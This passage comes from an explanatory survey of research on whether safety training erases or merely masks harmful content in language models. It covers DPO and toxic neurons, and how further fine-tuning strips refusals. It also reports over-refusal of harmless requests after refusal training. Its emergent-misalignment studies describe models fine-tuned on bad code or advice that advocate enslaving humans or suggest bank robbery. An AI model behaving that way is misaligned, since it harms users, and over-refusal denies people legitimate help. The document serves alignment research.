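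The proof uses linear regression with more weights than data points, so that many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Two models train on the same datasets, $A$ and $B$. One takes $A$ first and the other takes $B$ first, and each stage has a penalty for moving far from the weights of the stage before. The models end up with different weights, $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$. Both then unlearn the same forget set of $k$ examples by gradient ascent with step size $\eta$. If $X_U$ is the matrix of inputs in the forget set, the difference between the two models after $t$ steps is

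$$\Delta\theta_t = \Big(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U\Big)^t\, \Delta\theta_0.$$

Each step multiplies the part of the difference that lies along the forget set's inputs by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.1, that part grows about 117-fold in 50 steps. Yu and colleagues show that the average squared gap between the two models' predictions on test data eventually grows at least exponentially. The two models therefore cannot both stay close to the same retrained model, and a method that doesn't use a model's history cannot correct for this.

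The two models arguably should not share a target, because a never-exposed model that follows the same order of stages as the original would also differ between the two histories. This objection weakens the theorem for short runs but not for long ones, because the distance between two fixed targets stays the same while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. However, in this linear setting, long runs of gradient ascent also make the error on the forget set grow exponentially, which ruins a model whatever its history.

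Whether order matters within the few steps that developers use is therefore a question for experiments. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets. They changed one dataset's place in the sequence each time, then unlearned that dataset with three local methods. Models trained on the same data in different orders diverged within a few steps of unlearning. For the two largest models, the effect on accuracy in school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning progressed least when the dataset had come last.

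The theorem does not apply to methods that also use the retain set, to training designed from the start to allow later removal, or to certified procedures with stronger access to the model or data. It also does not support the idea that unwanted content always survives, because a model can instead miss the target by moving too far from the forget set.

The order effects count against elasticity in its original form. That theory treats the model as compressing all four datasets jointly, so their order should make no difference. In these experiments, the effects of the most recent dataset were usually the hardest to remove, whereas elasticity predicts that the effects of the smallest dataset are the easiest to remove. But all four were fine-tuning datasets of a few thousand examples each, so the experiments could not show how the effect of recency compares with the effect of size when the pretraining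 corpus has trillions of tokens.

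## What fine-tuning changes inside the weights

The KL penalty, elasticity and the harm horizon are all reasons to expect that post-training leaves much of the base model in place. These arguments go from the training objective to the outputs and leave out the weights, which researchers can inspect in open models. A safety-trained model has the same layout as its base model, so they can compare any weight before and after training and test which changes make the output milder.

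### Keys, values and patches

For each token, a transformer passes a list of numbers called the residual stream from layer to layer. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) processes each token separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the closest matches get the highest probabilities.

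A feed-forward layer is a sum over neurons. For an input $x$,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x).$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs set off neuron $i$, the function $\sigma$ turns the match into an activation $m_i$, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the stream. Value vectors have the same length as token vectors, so multiplying the two shows which words a neuron makes more likely. (Newer models such as Llama compute $m_i$ in a slightly more complicated way, but the sum has the same form.)

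Training can reduce the effect of a neuron that promotes abusive text by changing either its output or its input. It can rewrite the neuron's value vector, which changes what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. Or it can change the residual stream that reaches the neuron, so that the neuron rarely fires but can still promote abusive text when it does.

Probes help to find such neurons. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), probes became a standard tool between about 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to look for grammatical information in language models.

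Activation patching tests causes more directly. The researcher records activations in one run, substitutes some of them into a second run, and measures how the output changes. The two runs can use different prompts or different models. If copying some neurons' activations from a safety-trained model into its base model makes the base model much less toxic, those activations account for much of the reduction in toxicity that the training achieved.

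### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

The best-known study of this kind is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024). They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, 4,096 neurons per feed-forward layer and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers. They first trained a probe on a set of 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it correctly classified 94 percent of the held-out comments. The probe is a vector of the same length as the residual stream, so it gives a direction for toxicity there.

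They then looked for the value vectors closest to that direction by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and kept the top 128. One vector in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". To check that these vectors matter, the researchers gave the model the 1,199 RealToxicityPrompts that provoke the most extreme output and subtracted a vector from the final residual stream as it wrote. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 with the layer-19 vector alone and to 0.245 with the probe direction.

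For DPO, Lee and colleagues next built 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own most likely text, and the rejected one was generated with PPLM, the steering method that performed well in RealToxicityPrompts, which they used here to steer the text towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, with a toxicity score of 0.208.

DPO hardly changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO counterpart. But the toxic neurons fired less because the residual stream reaching them had shifted away from the region where their keys respond.

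That shift came from many small changes to value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the stream, because GPT-2's $\sigma$ gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero, which reverses the sign of their value vectors' contributions. Suppose 4,000 such neurons have an activation of −0.1, and training makes a small change to each of their value vectors, adding 0.005 along some direction. The stream then moves by $4{,}000 \times 0.005 \times (-0.1) = -2$ along that direction.

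Lee and colleagues also made a few of the toxic neurons in the DPO model activate on a wider range of inputs. Toxicity returned to about its original level, while fluency was almost unaffected. The old value vectors could therefore still promote toxic output when activated.

The figure of 0.99 holds across the whole network, including the weights that carried out the change, so it cannot be used to distinguish what DPO altered from what it left alone. The training data also favoured the explanation the researchers found. PPLM used the researchers' own toxicity probe to generate the rejected texts, so DPO trained the model away from text produced along that probe's direction. Making toxic neurons fire more shows that they can cause toxicity, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by making them fire less.

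### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that last step with activation patching. Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, co-wrote this correction. The team repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, using the same pairs. Then, in each model as it was before DPO, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and measured toxicity with the Detoxify classifier.

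This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 percent of the improvement, depending on the model. It should have reproduced most of the improvement if reduced activity in toxic neurons were the main mechanism. Counting only neurons whose value vectors promote recognisably toxic words lowered the range to 0.4 to 20 percent.

The rest came from small shifts spread over the whole network. A neuron's effect on toxicity is its activation times the alignment of its value vector with the toxicity direction, and either factor can be negative. That gives four groups of neurons that can help:

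| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change that lowers toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | positive | activation falls |
| towards toxicity | negative | activation becomes more negative |
| away from toxicity | positive | activation rises |
| away from toxicity | negative | activation rises towards zero |

The original account covered only part of the first group. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group makes up about a quarter of the neurons that helped. In GPT-2 Medium, the two groups with negative activations make up 90 percent. Patching all four groups at once came close to DPO's reduction in two models and went beyond it in the other two:

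| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's reduction | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The four groups together contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell during DPO, which is 52 to 58 percent of a model's neurons, or about 239,000 in Llama. The solid finding is that DPO's effect is spread across many neurons. Patching these neurons would be expected to lower toxicity, because they were selected for having moved in that direction. Patching could beat DPO probably because it left out the neurons whose contribution to toxicity rose.

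A further experiment supports this. Yang and colleagues left the original models' weights unchanged, as PPLM does, and adjusted the activations of 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, up or down according to the neuron's group. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO had in all four models, though the text matched real Wikipedia continuations somewhat less well.

The correction mainly concerns how DPO avoids toxicity. Yang and colleagues agree with the original study that toxicity remains. The value vectors in all four models kept a cosine similarity of 0.99, and they describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked". But the correction weakens part of the argument for persistence. Lee and colleagues reported that particular neurons were intact, but if toxicity depends on hundreds of thousands of neurons, the survival of 128 is weaker evidence. Still, nothing in these networks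 moved far, and in GPT-2 at least, the old neurons still produce toxic text when activated.

Both papers suggest that DPO's KL penalty kept the weights close to their starting values. This explanation is plausible, but the penalty applies to outputs, and a short training run with small steps would also leave the weights nearly unchanged.

### Replacing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, asked how much of alignment a model could acquire without changing its internal processing. They froze every transformer layer in the base versions of Llama 2 and trained only an addition $\Delta W$ to the final matrix $W$, which turns the residual stream $h$ into a score for each token. The new scores are $(W + \Delta W)h$. They trained $\Delta W$ to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities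 and those of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's aligned version of the same model. They call whatever such a layer can learn "superficial knowledge" because it can change which words the model chooses but not how the model relates one token to another.

| Model | Harmful answers (AdvBench) | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Truthful, informative answers (TruthfulQA) | School mathematics (GSM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 66% | 0.77 | 34% | 3.7% |
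| 7B base with new last layer | 0% | 0.00 | 66% | 14.0% |
| 7B Chat | 0% | 0.00 | 68% | 23.0% |
| 13B base | 80% | 0.85 | 23% | 6.6% |
| 13B base with new last layer | 0% | 0.00 | 55% | 22.6% |
| 13B Chat | 0% | 0.00 | 71% | 32.4% |

The new layer reproduced the whole safety gain but only 53 and 62 percent of the gain in mathematics. In one example, it gave the base model the chat model's step-by-step layout but not its accuracy in arithmetic. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model added up the prices of single boxes and ignored the quantities. With the new last layer, it worked through the problem in steps and got all three subtotals right, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model gave the correct total of 694.

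The new layer also brought the divergence from the chat model close to zero over about the first ten tokens, where Qi and colleagues had found that aligned and base models differ most. A gap remained later in the answer.

Superficial safety transfers between models. Chen and colleagues trained a second version that takes the base model's highest token scores as input instead of the residual stream. When they trained it on the 7B model and attached it to the 13B model, the share of harmful answers again fell from 80 percent to zero. They also attached it to a copy of Llama-2-Chat that further fine-tuning had made unsafe, and the share fell from 96 to 8 percent.

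In this experiment, undesirable content was certainly suppressed rather than erased, because every layer before the last is identical to the base model's. A model can therefore score zero on a standard test of harmful answers while all its processing before the last layer is unchanged. The experiment shows that a last layer can imitate Llama-2-Chat on these tests, but not that Llama-2-Chat itself works this way. The training questions included 421 harmful requests and came from the same four datasets as the test questions, so the zero scores apply to a familiar kind of request. A change confined to the last layer is also not necessarily small, since the final matrix of the 7B model has about 131 million weights.

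### Whether safety has a place of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched the weights of five Llama and Qwen models (about 1 to 7 billion parameters) for a separable component left by ordinary safety training, and did not find one. One might expect such a component if a bolt-on layer can make a model safe, and several proposed defences assume it exists and try to protect it during later fine-tuning.

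Researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and found the main directions of the change with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by size. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. Both kinds of training used the main directions equally, and to the same extent as randomly chosen directions. If the main directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have used them more than mathematics training did.

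The main directions affected behaviour more than random directions did, in both useful and harmful training. In the smallest Qwen model, keeping a quarter of the directions gave 53 percent accuracy in mathematics, compared with 50 percent for random directions. For harmful training, the scores were 1.80 and 1.65 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. When Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture with 20 percent harmful data and removed the main directions from the result, both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell. They also compared the weight changes in pairs and found that, for the aligned models, harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training, not with alignment.

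In their last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues found that the activations for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics prompts. From this and the weight results, they conclude that safety is not linearly separable in language models. That conclusion is too strong, because the overlap measure compares the directions in which activations vary most, and two sets of prompts can share all of those while differing reliably in one minor direction. Linear probes separated toxic from non-toxic comments with over 91 percent accuracy in all four of Yang and colleagues' models. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments do support the claim that no block of directions can be cut out or protected without affecting other abilities. They consider this compatible with earlier findings that a single direction in a model's activations strongly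 influences whether the model refuses a request.

In the last-layer experiment, the layer that removed harmful answers also improved mathematics and truthfulness. It contained a general style of answering that included refusal, so the experiment is not a counterexample either.

### Refusal depends on the training method

Most of this evidence comes from DPO or from finished chat models, and other methods may change the weights differently. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests: plain SFT, SFT on answers preceded by written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO. ORPO is a preference method that, unlike DPO, doesn't use a frozen reference copy of the model.

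Llama's base model gave harmful answers to 65.5 percent of the StrongREJECT jailbreak prompts, compared with 34.3 percent after SFT, 6.7 percent after SFT with reasoning and 1.2 percent after ORPO. All three methods also made the model refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous. The base model refused 6 percent of these, while the trained versions refused between 34 and 60 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues then patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts within each model to see which parts drive refusal. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after plain SFT, and a late feed-forward layer had the largest effect after SFT with reasoning. After ORPO, the effect was spread over many feed-forward layers. In all three models, the internal representations of refusal after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one produced by reasoning. An account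 of how DPO suppresses toxicity in GPT-2 may therefore not describe how another method produces refusals in another model.

The comparison is less controlled than "matched" implies. The SFT models trained on 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related examples, while ORPO used 11,179 preference pairs from a safety dataset, so the data may explain part of the difference. The measurements are also noisy. In two runs under the same conditions, the same Gemma model refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run but complied with them in the other.

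Nguyen and colleagues report that patching affected refusal from the first layer in eight of the nine trained models. They take this as a sign that models acquire concepts of harm in pretraining. But activations at the first layer are still close to the words of the prompt, so the effect may partly reflect the different wording of harmful and harmless requests. A 2025 study by Du and colleagues is more directly relevant to what the base model contributes. In their summary, post-training changed the direction associated with refusal but preserved the base model's representations of knowledge.

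### What an unchanged vector can prove

A value vector that promotes insults can't produce them alone. Earlier layers have to activate it at the right moment, and later layers have to preserve its contribution to the output. If training has disrupted either step, the vector can remain intact without giving the model a usable capability. The reactivation experiment in GPT-2 is valuable because it tested the whole process, but the researchers did this by intervening inside the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a prompt or a little further training would have the same effect.

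Toxicity is also an unusually easy case, because a single word can make a sentence toxic. Instructions for making a weapon require many facts in the right order, so they are unlikely to be stored in one vector. Evidence that swear words survive in GPT-2's value vectors does not show that this kind of knowledge survives in the same way.

Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning also cannot show whether content was erased. Cosine similarity measures how far the model has moved from its earlier state, not how close it is to a model that never saw the content. Researchers cannot compare the fine-tuned and never-exposed models vector by vector, because the order of neurons in a network is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, each with its key and value, changes many weights but leaves every output the same, so two models trained separately on identical data could look quite different.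 For the same reason, a large change in the weights would not prove that any content had been removed.

Finally, the most detailed case is GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights. Even in the corrected account, the toxic neurons explained far more of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium than in the larger Llama-3.1-8B. No model in these studies has more than 13 billion weights, and Nguyen and colleagues note that research on whether such internal mechanisms stay the same as models grow covers only models up to about 2.8 billion weights, with mixed results. The GPT-2 experiment also used only a few thousand preference pairs with one narrow aim, whereas a released model such as Olmo 3 goes through far more post-training, which may move the weights further.

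## What returns when an aligned model is trained further

After DPO, GPT-2's toxic neurons still worked when researchers activated them from inside the network. A test that needs no such intervention is to train an aligned model a little more, on data unrelated to the unwanted trait, and see whether the trait comes back. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tried this on small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They fine-tuned each one on Dolly, a set of 15,000 question-answering, writing and summarising tasks that does not intentionally contain toxic text. They then gave the models 2,400 prompts, most of them from RealToxicityPrompts, and counted the outputs that a hate-speech classifier labelled toxic. Base versions were available for four of the models:

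| Toxic outputs | Base model | Developer's chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

If a trait reappears quickly during training on data that do not teach it, it was probably still in the weights. Gemma-2-2B fits this reasoning well because its toxicity ended up close to its base model's, as elasticity would also predict. The other results fit less well. Gemma-2B became considerably more toxic than its base model, which a return to earlier behavior alone cannot explain, and Llama-2-7B did not become more toxic.

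A trait's return has other possible explanations. The model may have learned the trait afresh from something unnoticed in the new data. The control for this, as in any relearning test, is to give the same further training to a model that was never exposed to the trait. Or the model may only have stopped refusing. A chat model can avoid toxic continuations by declining to continue, and once it stops declining, it produces them at the base model's rate. The control here is a model that never had refusal training. If the trait grows in that model too, something other than lost refusals must be responsible. Hawkins and colleagues used neither control.

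When further training removes a model's refusals, that is still evidence that the ability to write the refused content survived safety training. It is weaker evidence that undesirable dispositions survived, because a model that writes insults on request is not necessarily inclined to insult people.

### The wrapper experiments

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, did all the pretraining themselves, so they could make the comparison with a never-exposed model. They trained small transformers on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a certain letter occurs. In one version, 999 of every 1,000 counting tasks involved counting the letter *a* and one involved counting *b*. They then fine-tuned the model only on counting *b*, using strings that each contained exactly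 one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

The model apparently did this, since its answers were good on strings with this regularity and poor on strings without it. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the activations. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count *a* again and became worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call the deleted part a "wrapper", meaning a small transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of a capability from pretraining.

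These results were clearest when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. At a tenth, the probe became less accurate in the version with few *b* tasks. Real post-training can use rates above or below this range, relative to pretraining. Olmo 3's SFT stage peaked at about a sixth of its peak pretraining rate, while its DPO and reinforcement learning stages used less than a hundredth.

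The researchers then trained the models to count *a* again. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models that had been trained on *b* often enough in pretraining recovered the ability within 100 to 1,000 gradient steps. In the version with the wrapper, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A control model whose pretraining had covered only *b* needed 4,500 steps, and learned the task only at the larger learning rate. In the case that best illustrates the wrapper, then, the old ability reduced the training needed by about a third, although the paper's abstract describes revival "after only a few gradient steps".

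Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write short children's stories. They pretrained a model on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned it in several ways to stop writing twists, and then trained it to write them again. Before this last stage, one fine-tuned version produced twists in 12 percent of its stories, the same as a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56 percent of its stories and the control in 31 percent. After 300 steps the figures were 69 and 44 percent, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on very few stories. The training loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

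So a capability survived fine-tuning in these small models, and it returned too quickly for fresh learning to explain. But counting letters and writing plot twists are very different from abuse or weapons, and pretraining had taught these skills repeatedly with clearly marked examples. Most undesirable content is more scattered in a large model's pretraining data.

### When ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

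Further fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals, as several groups have reported since 2023. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the size of this effect depends partly on the data that taught the model to refuse. The researchers trained their own chat models from the base versions of Llama 2, using 52,000 ordinary conversations and a set of safety examples, which were harmful requests paired with Llama-2-Chat's answers. For each later task, they chose three sets of 5,000 from the 7,774 available safety examples: those whose activations were most similar to the task's data, those least similar, and a random selection. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or on summaries of chat conversations, and used an automatic classifier to judge the models' answers to harmful requests.

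| Harmful answers | No safety data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before the later task | 63.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B after general instructions | 55.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B after summaries | 55.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B before the later task | 71.0% | 16.7% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| 13B after general instructions | 49.7% | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
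| 13B after summaries | 85.0% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

Safety training held up best when its examples least resembled the later task. The largest difference was 10.3 points, for the 13B model after fine-tuning on summaries. This probably overstates the effect of similarity, because the models with the most similar safety data were already about 6 points worse before that fine-tuning. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because the starting figures are averages over several later tasks. Similarity also mattered much less than the fine-tuning itself, which took even the best 13B model from about 10 to 70 percent.

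Hsiung and colleagues suggest that data similar to the safety examples activate the same internal pathways, so further training on them changes the weights that encode refusal. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. The most similar examples may also be less varied, and Huang and colleagues found that models lose safety faster when they learned it from less varied data.

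The models trained without safety data show how the others would behave if they had never learned to refuse. After further training on general instructions, the 13B models that had learned to refuse ended up close in safety to the one that never had, while the 7B models kept part of their safety. The models refused less often and answered as ordinary instruction-following models would, which explains these results without any new harmful trait. The loss of safety was also easy to limit. When safety examples made up 3 percent of the summary data, the three 7B models that had learned to refuse gave harmful answers only 2 to 4 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the one that had not.

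### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model afterwards gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and in some of them advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and weaker refusals cannot account for it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that misaligned answers made up 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48.

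When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of insecure code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared. The implied intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. But this contrast did not hold in Nadaf's fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, where models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5 to 8 percent) than those trained on plain insecure code (about 2 to 5 percent).

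Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the finding from code to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers from any one field, but not after training on correct answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

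Wang and colleagues also controlled for lost refusals by repeating the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. This model started with a misalignment score of 7 percent, confined to a few areas such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After training on wrong answers, it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained model was after the same training, so a loss of refusals does not explain why misalignment spread from car maintenance to bank robbery.

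New learning is harder to rule out, because thousands of harmful answers do teach a model to harm its users, and it could generalise from them without reviving anything from pretraining. Wang and colleagues offer an indirect argument against this explanation. They used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it also became misaligned. A reward is a single number for each answer and carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect that the training drew on something the model already represented.

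### Features for bad characters

To find out what that might be, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using a sample of the model's pretraining data, and the resulting dictionary had 2.1 million features. They looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o was trained on wrong answers, and tested 1,000 of them by steering, which here means adding a multiple of the feature to the model's activations while it writes.

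Wang and colleagues found that one feature, which they named the "toxic persona", affected misalignment most strongly. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. In WebText, the corpus whose toxicity Gehman and colleagues had measured, the passages that activate the feature most are mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. The feature also responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role.

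Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining. Training on wrong answers then strengthens the characters who would give such answers, since that is one way to lower the loss, and this also strengthens the rest of those characters' behaviour. Several of the other features that most affected misalignment concern sarcasm rather than malice, including satirical bad advice and descriptions of what not to do. The mix of active features also varied with the training data.

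Since steering works on the original GPT-4o, the direction existed before the model saw any of the wrong advice. Nadaf tested more strictly whether such directions exist before fine-tuning, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model processed identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf extracted a small group of directions from the differences in activations, and these overlapped heavily across four unrelated fields. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the extracted directions to the model without fine-tuning it produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

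The removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, which makes the fall to zero less impressive because the model had nothing to generalise. The experiments don't show where the directions came from, because Nadaf extracted them from a model that had already been through post-training, which could have created or reshaped them.

Emergent misalignment also appears easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. If fast recovery implies that the original behavior persisted, the helpful assistant was still in the weights too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but differences in the length of the training answers largely explained it, which is a reason to be cautious about such fast recoveries.

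### Tracing the features to web pages

If these features come from pretraining, it should be possible to find the kinds of document that produced them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such documents using four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field, then compared the two to cancel out changes that any training on medicine or law would cause. Manual selection left 126 candidate features, and steering with 25 of them made a well-behaved model misaligned.

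In Gemma 3 27B, a feature for "harmful jailbreak persona" produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. In Gemma 2 9B, the best feature produced them 35 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best feature reached 16 percent, which was lower than fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never produced coherent misaligned answers.

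Steering could also reduce the rate of misaligned answers to about 1 percent. In Gemma 2, one of the features that did this represents polite expressions of uncertainty, and strengthening it cut misaligned answers after medical training from 27.5 to 1.25 percent. Pushing a model towards politeness can evidently suppress misalignment regardless of what caused it, so suppressing it this way does not show what the cause was.

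Vetter and colleagues then ran one million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each feature. They used documents from Olmo 3's open training corpus because the developers of these four models have not published their own. The top documents included fan pages about fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and stories of domination and control. Features related to sarcasm responded to irony and mockery on many subjects. A filter that looks for toxic words would probably miss much of this text.

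The ranking shows what kind of text a feature responds to now, which may not be the text that created it. A feature for villainy, for example, would respond to villains in any corpus. The researchers therefore fine-tuned three of the models on the documents. With human-written text, even in question-and-answer form, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4 percent, with less than 10 percent incoherence. Synthetic answers based on random documents produced a misalignment rate of 4 percent in the same model.

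The subject of the documents therefore has some effect, but only after a model has rewritten them. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic answers attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than teach a new one. However, the human-written documents may have failed because they are poor training data for a chat model, as the incoherence suggests. Their failure would then be weak evidence of where the character came from.

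### A revived character or a collapsed one

Costa and Vicente (2026) offer a different explanation in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They argue that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, whether or not it also favours a dark one. They asked four models to answer a 30-item questionnaire on moral values while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings (0 or 5) 73 percent of the time, up from 19 percent. Answers to repeated questions also became less stable. Training on secure code had some of the same effects, raising GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48 percent, so part of the change comes from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

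Their most direct evidence against the idea that misalignment revives a villainous character comes from comparing moral profiles. They had three of the original models play eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a corrupt gang enforcer. These characters rated care and fairness low. The misaligned versions of the same models, answering as themselves, still rated care and fairness high and raised their ratings for other values. None of the eight characters matched this profile.

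That result is stronger evidence against these eight villains than against villains in general. GPT-5.4 wrote all the descriptions, and the characters are open about their cruelty, whereas a deceitful villain would claim to value care and fairness. Several of Wang and colleagues' features suggest a character who gives bad advice sarcastically, and none of the eight is like that. A tendency to choose high numbers would, on its own, also raise most of the ratings.

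Evidence from inside the model is suggestive but thin. Costa and Vicente recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B on 1,000 role-play prompts and estimated how many directions the differences between characters occupied. In the final layer, training on insecure code reduced this number by 10.5 percent from the original model, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap was only half a point. Each condition also had only one training run. Shifting every character equally in the same direction would not change this measure, so the drop in the final layer suggests more than all the characters becoming uniformly more villainous.

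Other results are evidence against a wholesale change of character, but they don't support collapse either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used each model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far test prompts were from the harmful training data. Prompts farther from the data tended to get less evil answers after fine-tuning (average rank correlation −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset). Models that were only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern. The correlations overstate how well distance predicts a single answer, because they use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the direction associated with misalignment after training on insecure code was also almost unrelated to the one after training on bad medical advice. These results might come from several characters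 or habits that different prompts bring out, but not from a single villainous character that answers every prompt.

A model may misbehave after fine-tuning because a particular character has been strengthened, or because the model is drifting back towards its unaligned base. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) argues that the two look the same in a model's behaviour but differ in the geometry of its activations.

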